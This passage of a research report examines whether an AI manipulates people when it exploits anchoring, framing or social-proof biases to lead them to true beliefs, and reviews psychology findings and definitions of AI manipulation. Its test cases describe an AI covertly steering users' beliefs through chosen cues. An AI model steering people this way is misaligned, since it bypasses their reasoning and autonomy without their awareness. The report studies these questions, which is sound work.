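# Exploiting cognitive biases to produce true beliefs, and whether that is manipulation

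## The question and three test cases

Things other than evidence can change what people believe, such as the wording of a statistic or a number that somebody mentioned a minute earlier. Psychologists have studied these effects for half a century, and a speaker who knows their results can use them. Most writing on the subject concerns speakers who want to sell something or spread a falsehood. This report is about whether it is manipulation when a speaker says only true things and relies on a known bias in human judgement to lead the listener to a true belief.

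People's first reactions to this differ. The listener is better informed than she was, and nobody lied to her. But at least part of what persuaded her was not a reason to believe the claim, and a liar could have used the same technique.

### Credence, evidence and bias

A person's credence in a claim is how confident she is in it, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) use the older term "subjective probability" and explain it through the bets a person would accept. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in rain tomorrow regards odds of three to one in favor of rain as fair.

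A fact is evidence for a claim if it is more likely to turn up when the claim is true than when it is false. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's examples, two thirds of the balls in an urn are one colour and one third another, and the players do not know whether most are red or white. One player draws four red balls and one white. Each red ball is twice as probable if the urn is mostly red, and each white ball half as probable. Starting from even odds, the five balls therefore give odds of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ½, or 8 to 1, that the urn is mostly red, which is a credence of about 0.89. A second player draws twelve red and eight white, which gives 16 to 1, or about 0.94. But most people feel that the first draw is stronger evidence, because the proportion of red is higher in it. Their estimates also tend to fall far short of the correct odds.

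Going by the proportion is a heuristic, a mental shortcut that replaces a hard judgement with an easy one. Heuristics usually serve people well. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's examples, people judge distance partly by how sharply they see an object, which works because distant objects look hazier. But it also leads them to overestimate distances in fog and underestimate them in very clear air. Errors like these, in a predictable direction, are called cognitive biases. They can be exploited because someone can predict which way a judgement will be wrong.

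The urn also shows how a bias could move someone toward the truth. Suppose the first player has a credence of only 0.7 after seeing her five balls. A cue is any feature of how a claim is presented that changes how readily people believe it. A well-chosen cue might raise her credence to 0.89 without her seeing another ball. She would then have exactly the credence that her evidence supports, although the cue would have caused the rise from 0.7.

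### Nudges aimed at belief

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the word "nudge" in 2008. A nudge is a change in how options or information are presented that shifts people's behavior predictably without removing options or making them significantly harder or more expensive to choose. Putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but taking the brownies off the menu or taxing them is not.

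A doxastic nudge is a nudge aimed at what someone believes. Grundmann's examples in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* include setting an anchor before someone estimates a number, framing a claim persuasively and presenting it as common ground. On his definition, the nudger makes a belief more likely by triggering "shallow" mental processes, which are fast and involve little or no deliberation. The nudger doesn't change how the listener represents the facts, and the listener can still revise the belief when further evidence comes in, which distinguishes nudging from brainwashing.

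Piedrahita and Vermaire (2025), in *Nudging for Judging that p*, object that speed is the wrong criterion for a nudge. If a man takes a new phone out of his pocket, his friend quickly comes to believe, without deliberation, that he has a new phone, but he has simply shown her good evidence. Adding that a nudge must leave the represented facts unchanged might exclude this case, but it would exclude too much else. When a campaign hires a beloved actor to read its advertisement, viewers learn the new fact that this actor appears in it, yet the advertisement still looks like a nudge.

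Their own definition keeps the condition about control but replaces the psychological condition with one about reasons. An influence on belief is a doxastic nudge if its rational force does not explain its effect. The actor's presence may be slight evidence that the message is true, but the campaign is counting on his voice and old roles to persuade people more than that evidence could. So an influence can give people a reason and still be a nudge, if its effect is out of proportion to the reason. This definition seems more useful here because it replaces a vague worry about "bypassing" thought with something one could in principle measure. But it also makes it harder to tell at a glance whether a given cue is a nudge.

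### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change someone's mind short of forcing it. The least controversial kind is rational persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, describes it as influencing people through honest and rational arguments, so that they authentically endorse their new beliefs. The report describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

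The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion. Its everyday examples include guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and gaslighting, which means making someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on yours. Whether every influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion counts as manipulation is an open question. Until the report sets out the competing definitions, the word can refer to any influence of this disputed kind.

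Deception is more clearly defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, by James Edwin Mahon, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is a success verb, so if the listener does not end up with the false belief, the speaker has only tried to deceive her. A speaker can deceive without saying anything false. A person with a doctorate who books a restaurant table as "Dr.", hoping that the staff will take him for a wealthy physician, says something true but deceives them if they do. Philosophers call this paltering.

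The speaker in this case does not deceive the listener, because the listener's new belief is true. Some philosophers also count it as deception to make someone keep a false belief, lose a true one or fail to gain a true one, but none of these happens to a listener who gains a true belief about the matter at hand.

Two gaps remain. The first is that a speaker can deceive someone about a side issue while telling the truth about the main one, for instance by faking an accent. Similarly, an AI that passed off a carefully chosen number as a random one would deceive the learner about the number, even if her estimate turned out to be good. The test cases below exclude this by stipulating that the listener picks up no false belief along the way and that the AI does nothing to stop her from noticing its method. The second gap is that the AI does not volunteer that it picked its words for their effect.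 On the widest definition that Mahon discusses, this silence could count as deception, because it allows someone to go on without a true belief. But by that definition, nearly every conversation would involve deception. Mahon also records the objection that leaving a person ignorant is different from leaving her mistaken.

### The three cases

In each of the following cases, an AI knows something true that a listener does not yet believe, or does not believe firmly enough. The AI says nothing false. It chooses its words because it expects them to move her toward the truth, and they do.

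In ANCHOR, an AI asks a learner whether a rate is above or below a number close to the true value, which the AI has chosen, before the learner estimates the rate. Anchoring is the tendency of numerical estimates to move toward a number seen beforehand. Tversky and Kahneman used a wheel of fortune to supply the number, then asked people to estimate the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The group that started from 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and the group that started from 65 gave 45. ANCHOR uses the same procedure, but a speaker who knows the answer chooses the number. Today 54 of the 193 member states are African, or 28 percent. Suppose that an AI tutor asks "Is it more or less than 30 percent?", and a learner who would otherwise have guessed 45 says 33. The tutor has only asked a question, so it has asserted nothing false. The target belief is that the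 rate lies near its true value.

In the FRAME case, a listener wants to know whether a vaccine is safe. The AI tells her that 999 of 1,000 vaccinated people have no severe side effects. It could instead have told her that 1 in 1,000 does. We stipulate that the figure is correct, and the target belief is that severe side effects are rare. Both statements describe the same fact, but people judge it differently depending on which one they hear. This difference is called a framing effect.

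Piedrahita and Vermaire, in *Nudging for Better Beliefs*, discuss a closely related case. A surgeon can tell a patient that ninety of a hundred people are alive five years after an operation, or that ten are dead. They imagine a health system that trains its doctors to use the second version so that fewer patients ask for the operation. They ask what a patient who now thinks the operation dangerous could complain about, since nobody forced him to believe it and the information was as true as the alternative. If it was silly of him to let the wording sway him, perhaps that is his own fault. They leave the matter open. Their example also shows that the same true statistic can make an operation seem safer or more dangerous, depending on which half the speaker mentions.

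SOCIAL PROOF. Social proof is the tendency to believe or do what one is told that others believe or do. In this case, a listener has just read a post claiming that human activity is not warming the planet. She already knows that most people in her country believe it is, and the AI reminds her of this as she makes up her mind about the post. The reminder is accurate and the majority is right, so the target belief, that human activity is warming the planet, is true. Her prior knowledge matters because a person who hears a poll result for the first time learns something she might reasonably take into account. The AI tells this listener nothing new about majority opinion and chooses only when to remind her of it.

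The cases differ in how much a careful learner could infer from the cue. The number in ANCHOR comes from a speaker who knows the answer, so a learner who realised this could treat it as a hint. The wording in FRAME doesn't change the arithmetic, though it may reveal what the speaker thinks. The cue in SOCIAL PROOF repeats information the learner already has. Whether these differences matter depends on the account of manipulation.

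### Three questions that people run together

Three questions need separate answers: whether the AI manipulated the listener, whether it did anything wrong, and whether the belief she ends up with is any good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the identification question (which influences are manipulative) from the evaluation question (when and why manipulation is immoral). Ordinary speech blurs the two because calling someone manipulative is usually a criticism. But several philosophers hold that a nudge can be manipulative and still justified. Answering both questions together can also commit someone to a view few would accept. If manipulation is every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and it is always wrong, then rational persuasion is the only legitimate influence.

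The quality of the belief is a separate matter. Grundmann imagines a woman, Judith, who has enough evidence for some truth but does not respond to it, perhaps because of confirmation bias (the habit of favouring whatever fits one's existing views). More arguments will not help. Her well-meaning acquaintance Arthur sets another bias against the first, and she comes to believe the truth. Her evidence supports this belief, but she does not hold it because of that evidence, and philosophers disagree about whether it can amount to knowledge. Grundmann thinks that under certain assumptions it can, and calls it a "completely independent question" whether anyone should nudge people in this way. Such nudging might interfere with their autonomy, and it misses a chance to make them more resistant to less benevolent nudgers. So whether an influence is wrongful does not determine whether it produces knowledge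 or only a lucky true belief.

If we keep the questions separate, we can't conclude that nobody was manipulated simply because the belief is true, or that somebody did wrong simply because they used a bias. Either conclusion might be correct, but both arguments are missing a step.

### AI systems that already correct beliefs

This matters outside philosophy mainly because AI systems take part in people's disputes about facts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that users of the social network X sent to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Such requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the bots.

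AI systems can also change people's minds when used to persuade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,190 people discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI over three turns. Their belief in it fell by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. The report calls this "arguably beneficial persuasion". In one conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with a participant that burning jet fuel is not hot enough to melt steel, then explained that steel loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius. This is ordinary evidence, unlike ANCHOR or SOCIAL PROOF. But a system built to reduce belief as much as possible has no particular reason to use only evidence if a cue would reduce it further.

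Such a system also cannot avoid cues altogether. Anyone who reports a risk has to describe it in terms of the people harmed, the people unharmed, or both, and anyone who gives both has to put one first. Some defenders of nudging infer that choosing the wording deliberately cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the counterexample of a passenger on a packed train who cannot avoid bumping into people, but who uses the crush to knock a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse this bump, so inevitability is not a sufficient defence. The example leaves open whether steering someone toward a true belief is like the shove, because the shove makes the rival late for his interview, while the listener in FRAME ends up better informed.

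Developers who want to train or monitor their models against manipulation need a working definition of it. A filter that flagged every use of a known bias would stop the tutor in ANCHOR. A filter that flagged only false beliefs would allow all three cases, along with any other method of steering people that left them believing the truth.

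## How anchors, frames and social proof move beliefs, and whether they work as evidence

Whether the tutor in ANCHOR exploits a bias depends on why the learner's estimate moves. The learner may have stayed near 30 percent just because she had seen the number. But she may also have inferred, quickly and without noticing, that a tutor who asks about 30 percent probably knows the answer is near 30. In that case she took the question as a hint from someone who knows, which is not a mistake. The same doubt arises about frames and social proof, and experiments can address part of it.

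### Anchors

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number they have seen, adjust it until the answer seems plausible, and stop too early. Someone who starts at 65 percent stops near the top of the plausible range, and someone who starts at 10 percent near the bottom. Offering people money for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

*Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997) proposed a different mechanism. To decide whether a quantity is above or below the anchor, people first consider whether it might equal the anchor, which brings to mind facts that would fit. Those facts are still fresh when they make their own estimate. In one experiment, some people judged whether Mahatma Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, and others whether he died before or after 140. They then estimated his age at death. The estimates averaged about 50 after the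 low anchor and about 67 after the high one. Nobody could have taken either number as a hint, since everyone knows that Gandhi did not die as a child and that people do not live to 140. He died at 78, so the high anchor left people closer to the truth than the low one did.

*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated a set of classic experiments, including four anchoring questions, on 36 samples totaling 6,344 people. For one question, people estimated the distance from San Francisco to New York after seeing either 1,500 or 6,000 miles. All four anchoring effects appeared again, and all were larger than in the original study. Few findings in psychology have held up so well. But people answered moments after seeing the anchor, so we can learn little from these experiments about how firmly they believed their answers or how long those beliefs lasted.

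### Frames

The best-known framing experiment is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Participants imagined a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted, and chose between two programs. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the first program. The other group read about the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first program. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that they prefer a sure gain to a gamble but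 will gamble to avoid a sure loss.

Klein and colleagues found this effect again, at a little over half its original size. It is less certain whether the effect is an error. *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (David Mandel, 2014) found that most people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and that the effect vanished when the text specified exact numbers. If people understand one version as "at least 200 saved" and the other as "at least 400 dead", the two versions describe different programs to them, and it is reasonable for them to answer differently. *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* (Chick, Reyna and Corbin, 2016) removed the ambiguity and still found a framing effect, so the question is open.

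The FRAME case is an example of what psychologists call attribute framing. The speaker describes one property of the vaccine in positive or negative terms, and there is no gamble involved. The usual explanation is that the words "severe side effects" call up unpleasant thoughts by association, even in a sentence about how rare those effects are.

The wording in FRAME comes from an experiment in *Framing Messages for Vaccination Supporters* (2020), in which Altay and Mercier showed people in the United States and the United Kingdom either the positive or the negative version. Another pair of statements gave the share of medical scientists who think vaccines safe (90 percent) or the share who do not (10 percent). Participants rated how plausible the statements were and how willing they would be to pass them on, and the positive versions did better overall. According to a summary by The Communication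 Initiative, people also tended to pick positive statements when they had to argue against an opponent of vaccination. However, all the participants already favored vaccines, so the experiments show which true sentence supporters like to repeat, and much less about whether it would change the mind of the listener in FRAME.

Results from real vaccination campaigns are less consistent. In a preregistered experiment on COVID-19 boosters with 1,222 people in the UK, positive wording raised the intention to take the least familiar vaccine, Moderna's, among people who had been reluctant. For the familiar vaccines, the standard negative wording appeared to raise intentions. Altay and Mercier recommend testing frames case by case. An AI that assumed positive wording always reassures people would sometimes be wrong.

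### Social proof

Psychologists give two explanations of why people follow a majority. Deutsch and Gerard (1955) distinguished informational influence, where people take the judgement of others as evidence about the world, from normative influence, where they go along to fit in. Only informational influence could be a response to reasons for belief.

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people said aloud which of three lines matched a reference line, after several confederates of the experimenter had all given an obviously wrong answer. The real participants agreed with the confederates 37 percent of the time. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The Power of Social Influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people and found an error rate of 33 percent. When they used political statements instead of lines, people conformed 38 percent of the time. Paying for correct answers on the line task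 lowered the error rate to 25 percent, which suggests that some participants had seen the right answer but said the wrong one. Asch also found much less conformity when participants could write their answers privately.

Consensus messages come closer to what an AI fact-checker would do. In *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 participants that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Compared with a control group, these participants raised their estimates of how many scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations, but their own belief in climate change rose by only about 0.1. Most of them learned something they had not known, and the consensus seems like good evidence. If anything, many of them changed their own belief too little. The message also reported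 what experts think, while the reminder in SOCIAL PROOF reports what the general public thinks, which is weaker evidence about the climate.

### How far to trust the effect sizes

Research on these three cues is part of a larger literature on nudges, whose average effect is disputed. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists count as small to medium. It also found signs of publication bias, which arises because positive results are easier to publish than failures, but did not lower its main estimate to account for it. *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier and colleagues, 2022) made that adjustment and found an average of 0.04, with an interval that extended down to zero.

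Skepchick's *Study* (2022), a blog post about the exchange, reports that the effect disappeared in almost every category of nudge, but that many experts took a milder view. "Nudge" covers so many different interventions that an average across all of them may not mean much. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoided the problem of unpublished failures by using every trial that two American nudge units had run. Those nudges increased the targeted behavior by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals.

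Most of this research measured what people did, such as whether they saved money or ate fruit, so it is only indirect evidence about belief. The evidence for anchoring does not depend on this research, because Klein and colleagues published their results regardless of the outcome. For frames and social proof, the research is a reason to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory than in the famous experiments.

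### What a choice of words gives away

This doesn't settle whether people who respond to these cues are making a mistake. The information leakage hypothesis is that listeners can infer what a speaker thinks or recommends from the speaker's choice of frame or default. If it is right, two logically equivalent descriptions can carry different information, because speakers with different views would choose them.

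In *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals*, McKenzie and Nelson (2003) tested whether a speaker's choice of frame carries information and whether listeners pick it up. People who described a four-ounce cup filled to the two-ounce line tended to call it half full if it had been empty before and half empty if it had been full. Other participants, who heard only the description, correctly inferred whether the cup had started full or empty. Speakers made a similar choice when they described a medical treatment by how many patients survive or how many die, so a listener who hears "75 percent survive" can guess that the speaker considers this a good result compared with something else.

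McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) applied the idea to defaults in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*. A default is what happens to people who do nothing, such as being registered as an organ donor. Participants who were willing to donate their own organs were more likely to think that others should, and more likely to choose donation as the default. Participants told only which default a policymaker had set inferred what the policymaker wanted people to do. The same happened with retirement plans. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* reports a successful preregistered replication of these three studies with 602 Americans. The replication added a condition with no default. People still drew conclusions about what the policymaker thought, and they treated having no default as more like a default of not enrolling than a default of enrolling.

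McKenzie, Liersch and Sher, in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust*, conclude that framing and default effects have a rational, social explanation "at least in part". Gigerenzer (2015) goes further in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*. He accuses nudge advocates of judging people by "narrow logical norms" and of blaming the individual mind for harm caused by industries that spend billions nudging people toward unhealthy behavior.

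### Levy and Grundmann on giving reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy gives the most general version of the argument in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019), which holds that nudges typically work by giving people reasons, often as implicit testimony. A reason is a consideration in favor of a belief or an action, and a reasoning mechanism is one whose proper function is to respond to reasons according to their actual force. Such a mechanism can be fast and unconscious, and it still counts as a reasoning mechanism when it misfires.

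Levy's main example is the order of names on a ballot. Candidates at the top have a small advantage, and in Australia, where voting is compulsory, some voters number the candidates from top to bottom. This "donkey vote" makes up an estimated 0.7 percent of votes. Since officials order the names alphabetically or by lot, the order is not evidence of who would govern well. But when a friend lists restaurants, the ones she likes best usually come first, and Levy thinks voters treat the ballot as the same kind of recommendation. The effect is strongest among people who know little about the candidates, which fits his view because they have the most use for a recommendation.

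Levy reads a study of lung specialists similarly. Of those who decided from scratch whether a patient needed a CT scan, 54 percent ordered one. Of those who read that an emergency doctor had already ordered the scan, 71 percent let it go ahead rather than cancel it. The researchers called this a bias because they thought only clinical information should count. Levy answers that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the clinical information supports. That seems right, and a difference of 17 points is not obviously too large for a case that splits specialists almost evenly. But the study did not measure how much weight the other doctor's judgement deserved.

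People rely more on heuristics when they are tired or distracted, and Levy also argues that this need not be a sign of laziness. We should all give more weight to testimony when the speaker is more expert than we are, and someone too tired to assess a claim is less expert than usual.

Grundmann thinks that this over-intellectualizes what happens. A default may well be evidence of a recommendation, but people often keep it because changing it takes effort. In his later reply to critics, he suggests separating the two explanations by imagining that shoppers learn a supermarket has shelved its products at random. Placement at eye level would then not be a recommendation, yet he is sure that shoppers would still slightly favor the products there. He also points out that politicians and doctors have asked people to donate organs for many years, and that changing the default does far more than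 asking. If a default worked only as an implicit recommendation, it should not work better than an explicit one.

The supermarket is a thought experiment, but organ donation is a real difficulty for Levy. It is less clear that organ donation matters for belief. Inertia explains why someone doesn't fill in a form, but changing one's mind requires no such step. Piedrahita and Vermaire similarly observe that defaults of this kind probably change what people do without working through their beliefs. The best evidence for a nudge that influences people more than its reasons justify therefore comes from a cue unlike any of the three test cases.

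Grundmann's other counterexamples include loss aversion. People avoid an option when it is described as a loss, although a loss is not worth more than a gain of the same size. Levy replies that describing an option as a loss is itself a recommendation against it. Grundmann answers that the frame has the same effect when someone considers a hypothetical case and no speaker is recommending anything. Levy would then need one explanation for conversations and another for everything else. This is a good objection, although a habit acquired in conversation might well persist when people read alone.

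On social reference, Grundmann at first denied that the behavior of one's peers is any reason to behave likewise. Levy objected in a 2021 response in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective that consensus is strong evidence for a claim. This is true when people judge independently. If each of 101 people has a 60 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If they all copied the same newspaper, their agreement is no better evidence than the newspaper alone. Grundmann now accepts that consensus can be a good reason, but he doubts that people respond to it as one. He cites Asch's participants, who followed the group even when its answer contradicted what they saw, and an experiment in which people paid for their coffee more often when a picture of watching eyes hung behind the machine.

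We can't conclude much about belief from either result. Asch's participants resisted the group in most trials, and some who gave in did so out of politeness. The coffee study measured payments rather than beliefs, and later meta-analyses found that pictures of eyes do not make people more generous. Still, a picture of eyes seems to give people no reason to pay, so if the effect were real, it would be a clear example for Grundmann.

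Grundmann's strongest case is the affect heuristic, in which people answer a hard question by consulting their feelings. A voter who cannot tell which candidate is best picks the one she likes. In another of his examples, a court's press officer publishes pictures in which a murderer looks ugly and suspicious, and this leads the man's loyal supporters to believe he is guilty. Levy describes such a feeling as testimony from oneself and argues that gut feelings are usually right. Grundmann replies that "testimony" can only be a metaphor here. If the supporters already believed the man was guilty, that belief could not be a reason for itself, and if they merely dislike him, nothing follows about his guilt.

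That last step sets too high a standard for evidence. Grundmann similarly argues that we cannot infer how common something is from how easily examples come to mind, which is what people do when they use the availability heuristic. Piedrahita and Vermaire point out that evidence does not have to entail what it supports. We meet common things more often and so recall them more easily, which makes ease of recall some evidence of frequency. An uneasy feeling about someone who has behaved oddly may be evidence in the same way. A feeling that comes from a carefully chosen bad photograph is much weaker evidence, because the press officer could have produced it about anybody.

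Grundmann calls his verdict tentative and agrees that the dispute needs more experiments. He also mentions a meta-analysis in which implicit recommendation and attachment to the status quo were the two dominant explanations of default effects. That supports a mixed explanation over either philosopher's preferred account alone.

An appeal to leakage can't defend the part of a nudge's effect that leakage doesn't explain, and McKenzie and colleagues claim only a partial explanation. People may also infer a recommendation from a frame without that inference causing their choice. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out identical pairs of stockings, and shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right but explained their choice by its quality. Someone who reports that she followed an implicit recommendation may be making up a respectable reason in the same way. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein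 ran a fourth study to test whether the inferences cause the default effect, but it relied on such reports, and the replication covered only the other three. If leakage did explain the whole effect, the frame would be a way of giving people additional evidence and would no longer be a nudge.

### Influence out of proportion to reasons

Piedrahita and Vermaire think that Levy and Grundmann are arguing over the wrong question. Both ask whether the mental processes that nudges trigger respond to reasons. But the same process can produce a rational belief on one occasion and an irrational one on another. Their own definition therefore does not mention mental processes. A person or circumstance A doxastically nudges B into a doxastic state (a belief, a disbelief, a credence or a suspension of judgement) if and only if three conditions hold:

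- A makes B more likely to have the state by intervening in B's circumstances.
- A preserves B's rational control over the state.
- The rational force of the intervention does not explain its effect.

The condition about control excludes hypnosis, brainwashing and electrodes in the brain. The condition about rational force excludes ordinary ways of giving someone a reason, such as showing a friend a new phone. The definition does not require a good purpose, or any purpose, so an advertiser can nudge people for profit, and someone can nudge a friend by accident.

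Under the definition, a nudge can still give people a reason, because there is some reason for almost anything. There is even some reason to eat a car, since it contains iron and people need iron. The beloved actor in the campaign advertisement also gives viewers a reason, but if that reason were what persuaded them, the campaign could save money by just reliably telling voters that it had hired him. The example assumes that he persuades people beyond what the evidence supports, but real endorsements often work poorly. In ten survey experiments with 85,191 people during the COVID-19 pandemic, endorsements divided people by party, backfired or had no effect.

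The definition lets Piedrahita and Vermaire accept much of what Levy says about mechanisms. Voters who favor the first name on a ballot may be relying on a good habit of trusting lists. But the order of the names is no evidence about the candidates, and its effect on the vote is still out of proportion to its force as evidence. But they doubt Levy's stronger claim that people typically respond to nudges in proportion to the reasons these contain. They admit that future psychology might prove him right. Hardly anything would then count as a nudge in their sense, which they would accept because they think the idea of a nudge would then be of little interest.

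### Evidence and excess in the three cases

Their definition suggests a quantity one could try to measure: excess shift, the part of a change in credence beyond what the evidence in the cue warrants. Suppose a listener has a credence of 0.6 in a claim, or odds of 3 to 2. She then hears a frame that speakers use twice as often when the claim is true as when it is false. That doubles the odds to 3 to 1, so her credence should rise to 0.75. If it rises to 0.9, 0.15 of the increase is warranted and the other 0.15 is excess.

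The size of a shift in belief does not show what caused it. A listener might change her belief by exactly the amount a cue warrants, but only by luck, for example if a roulette wheel would have moved her just as far. The cue's rational force would then not explain its effect, and Piedrahita and Vermaire would still call it a nudge. To find the cause, an experimenter could keep the cue the same and vary how informative it is, as in Grundmann's randomized supermarket. If the effect stays the same when the cue becomes uninformative, people were not responding to the information.

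In ANCHOR, how much of the learner's move is excess depends on how reliable she thinks the tutor's number is. If she believes the tutor picked 30 percent at random, the number is no evidence about Africa's share of the United Nations, and her whole move from 45 to 33 is excess. If she considers the number about as reliable as her own guess, her best estimate is halfway between the two, at 37.5. She should then move 7.5 points but moves 12, so 4.5 points are excess. If she trusts the tutor more than herself, the excess shrinks and can disappear. But people also moved toward 140, an impossible age, when they estimated Gandhi's age, which is good reason to suspect that part of the learner's move has nothing to do with trust. The size of that part is unknown and probably varies between learners.

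FRAME gives the listener more evidence than the other two cases do, because both wordings state the actual rate of severe side effects. The choice of wording may add a little evidence, since it suggests that the speaker considers the vaccine safe, but only if the speaker knows more than the figure itself. Any other difference between the wordings' effects is bias. The negative wording may be the more misleading one. Suppose the figure supports a credence of 0.90 that severe side effects are rare, and listeners end up at 0.92 after the positive wording and at 0.75 after the negative one. The framing effect is then 0.17, but almost all of it comes from people who reacted too strongly to the words "severe side effects". Experiments that compare two frames usually report only the gap, so they cannot show how much excess shift there is in FRAME, or whether there is any.

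The listener in SOCIAL PROOF already knows what most people in her country believe, so the reminder gives her almost no new evidence, only a slight hint that the AI considers the majority's opinion relevant. Nearly all of her shift is excess, because excess shift compares the change in her credence with the evidence in the cue, not with everything she knows. But she may not have been thinking of the majority while she read the post. If so, her credence had fallen below what her evidence supported, and the reminder may just have raised it back to that level. She can therefore show a large excess shift and still end up no more confident than she should be.

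## Definitions of AI manipulation that count any exploitation of a bias

A listener can respond too strongly to a cue from an AI and still end up exactly as confident as her evidence warrants. Whether the AI has manipulated her depends on whether manipulation is defined by how she came to the belief (a process test) or by how the belief compares with the truth or with what she would endorse on reflection (an endpoint test). The philosopher Christian Tarsney has proposed an endpoint test for AI, but most AI researchers who define manipulation focus mainly on the process. Under several of their definitions, a speaker can manipulate someone into believing the truth.

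### What the system gains

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, wrote their definition for AI systems that act only by producing text. A system's communication is manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that meets two conditions:

- The response benefits the system.
- The response happens because the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation, because she adopted a faulty mental state, or because the system put her under pressure by imposing a cost for not doing what it says.

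It isn't obvious how anything could benefit a language model. Kenton and colleagues suggest judging this by the model's training objective, so that a response benefits the system if it brings higher reward. The benefit condition is meant to separate influence that training encourages from influence that happens by mistake.

The three test cases don't specify how the system was trained, so they may or may not meet this condition. If developers rewarded the tutor in ANCHOR for accurate estimates, it benefits when the learner's guess drops from 45 to 33. If they rewarded it only for good grammar, the same question with the same effect does not meet the condition. Oddly, a system trained to give people accurate beliefs meets the condition every time it succeeds.

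In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe incentive, intent, covertness and harm as possible ingredients of a definition, without committing to one definition. Incentive resembles Kenton and colleagues' benefit condition. A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so increases its reward during training. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the training objective alone doesn't determine whether a model learns to manipulate, since it can also learn by imitating manipulative text in its training data. An incentive also doesn't guarantee the behavior, because the system may never learn it.

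Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. All three test cases meet this condition by assumption, because the AI chooses its words for their expected effect. Intent would be hard to establish in a real system, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't require intent. Carroll and colleagues see a drawback in leaving it out too, since a system that tries random actions during training might manipulate someone once by accident.

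Neither incentive nor intent helps much with the question here. A good teacher has both.

### How the influence works

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, whether these cases count as manipulation depends mostly on the causes in the second condition. ANCHOR and FRAME involve no pressure. SOCIAL PROOF comes closer, because their examples of manipulation include telling someone that her friends would disapprove of her choice. But the AI in SOCIAL PROOF only reminds the listener what most people believe, and any penalty for disagreeing would come from other people. A faulty mental state is harder to rule out. The listener's new belief is true, but one might still call it faulty if she holds it for a bad reason.

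The remaining condition, bypassed deliberation, comes from philosophy, and Kenton and colleagues admit that it is hard to define. One way to apply it is to look for excess shift, the part of a change in belief that goes beyond the evidence in the cue, because deliberation cannot account for that part. On this reading, SOCIAL PROOF meets the condition, and so does ANCHOR to the extent that the learner is not just taking a hint from a knowledgeable tutor. FRAME may not meet it, because the positive wording might leave the listener with about the same belief she would have formed from the figure alone.

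Carroll and colleagues put more weight on covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change her. They think it is probably a requirement for manipulation. If she is aware of the influence, they call it persuasion when she assents to it and coercion when she does not. But it is unclear what she has to be unaware of. The listener in FRAME knows that she is asking an AI about a vaccine, and she may guess that it considers the vaccine safe. She probably does not know that it chose "999 of 1,000" for its effect. If awareness of the aim is enough, FRAME is not covert, but if she must also know the method, all three cases are. Researchers can't settle this just by asking people whether they noticed the influence, because the question may prompt them to say yes.

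The definition that mentions biases directly is by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They call an AI's output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- The system communicates it in a manner likely to get users to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behavior.
- It works by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics, or by misrepresenting information.
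- It does so in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the user's decision-making.

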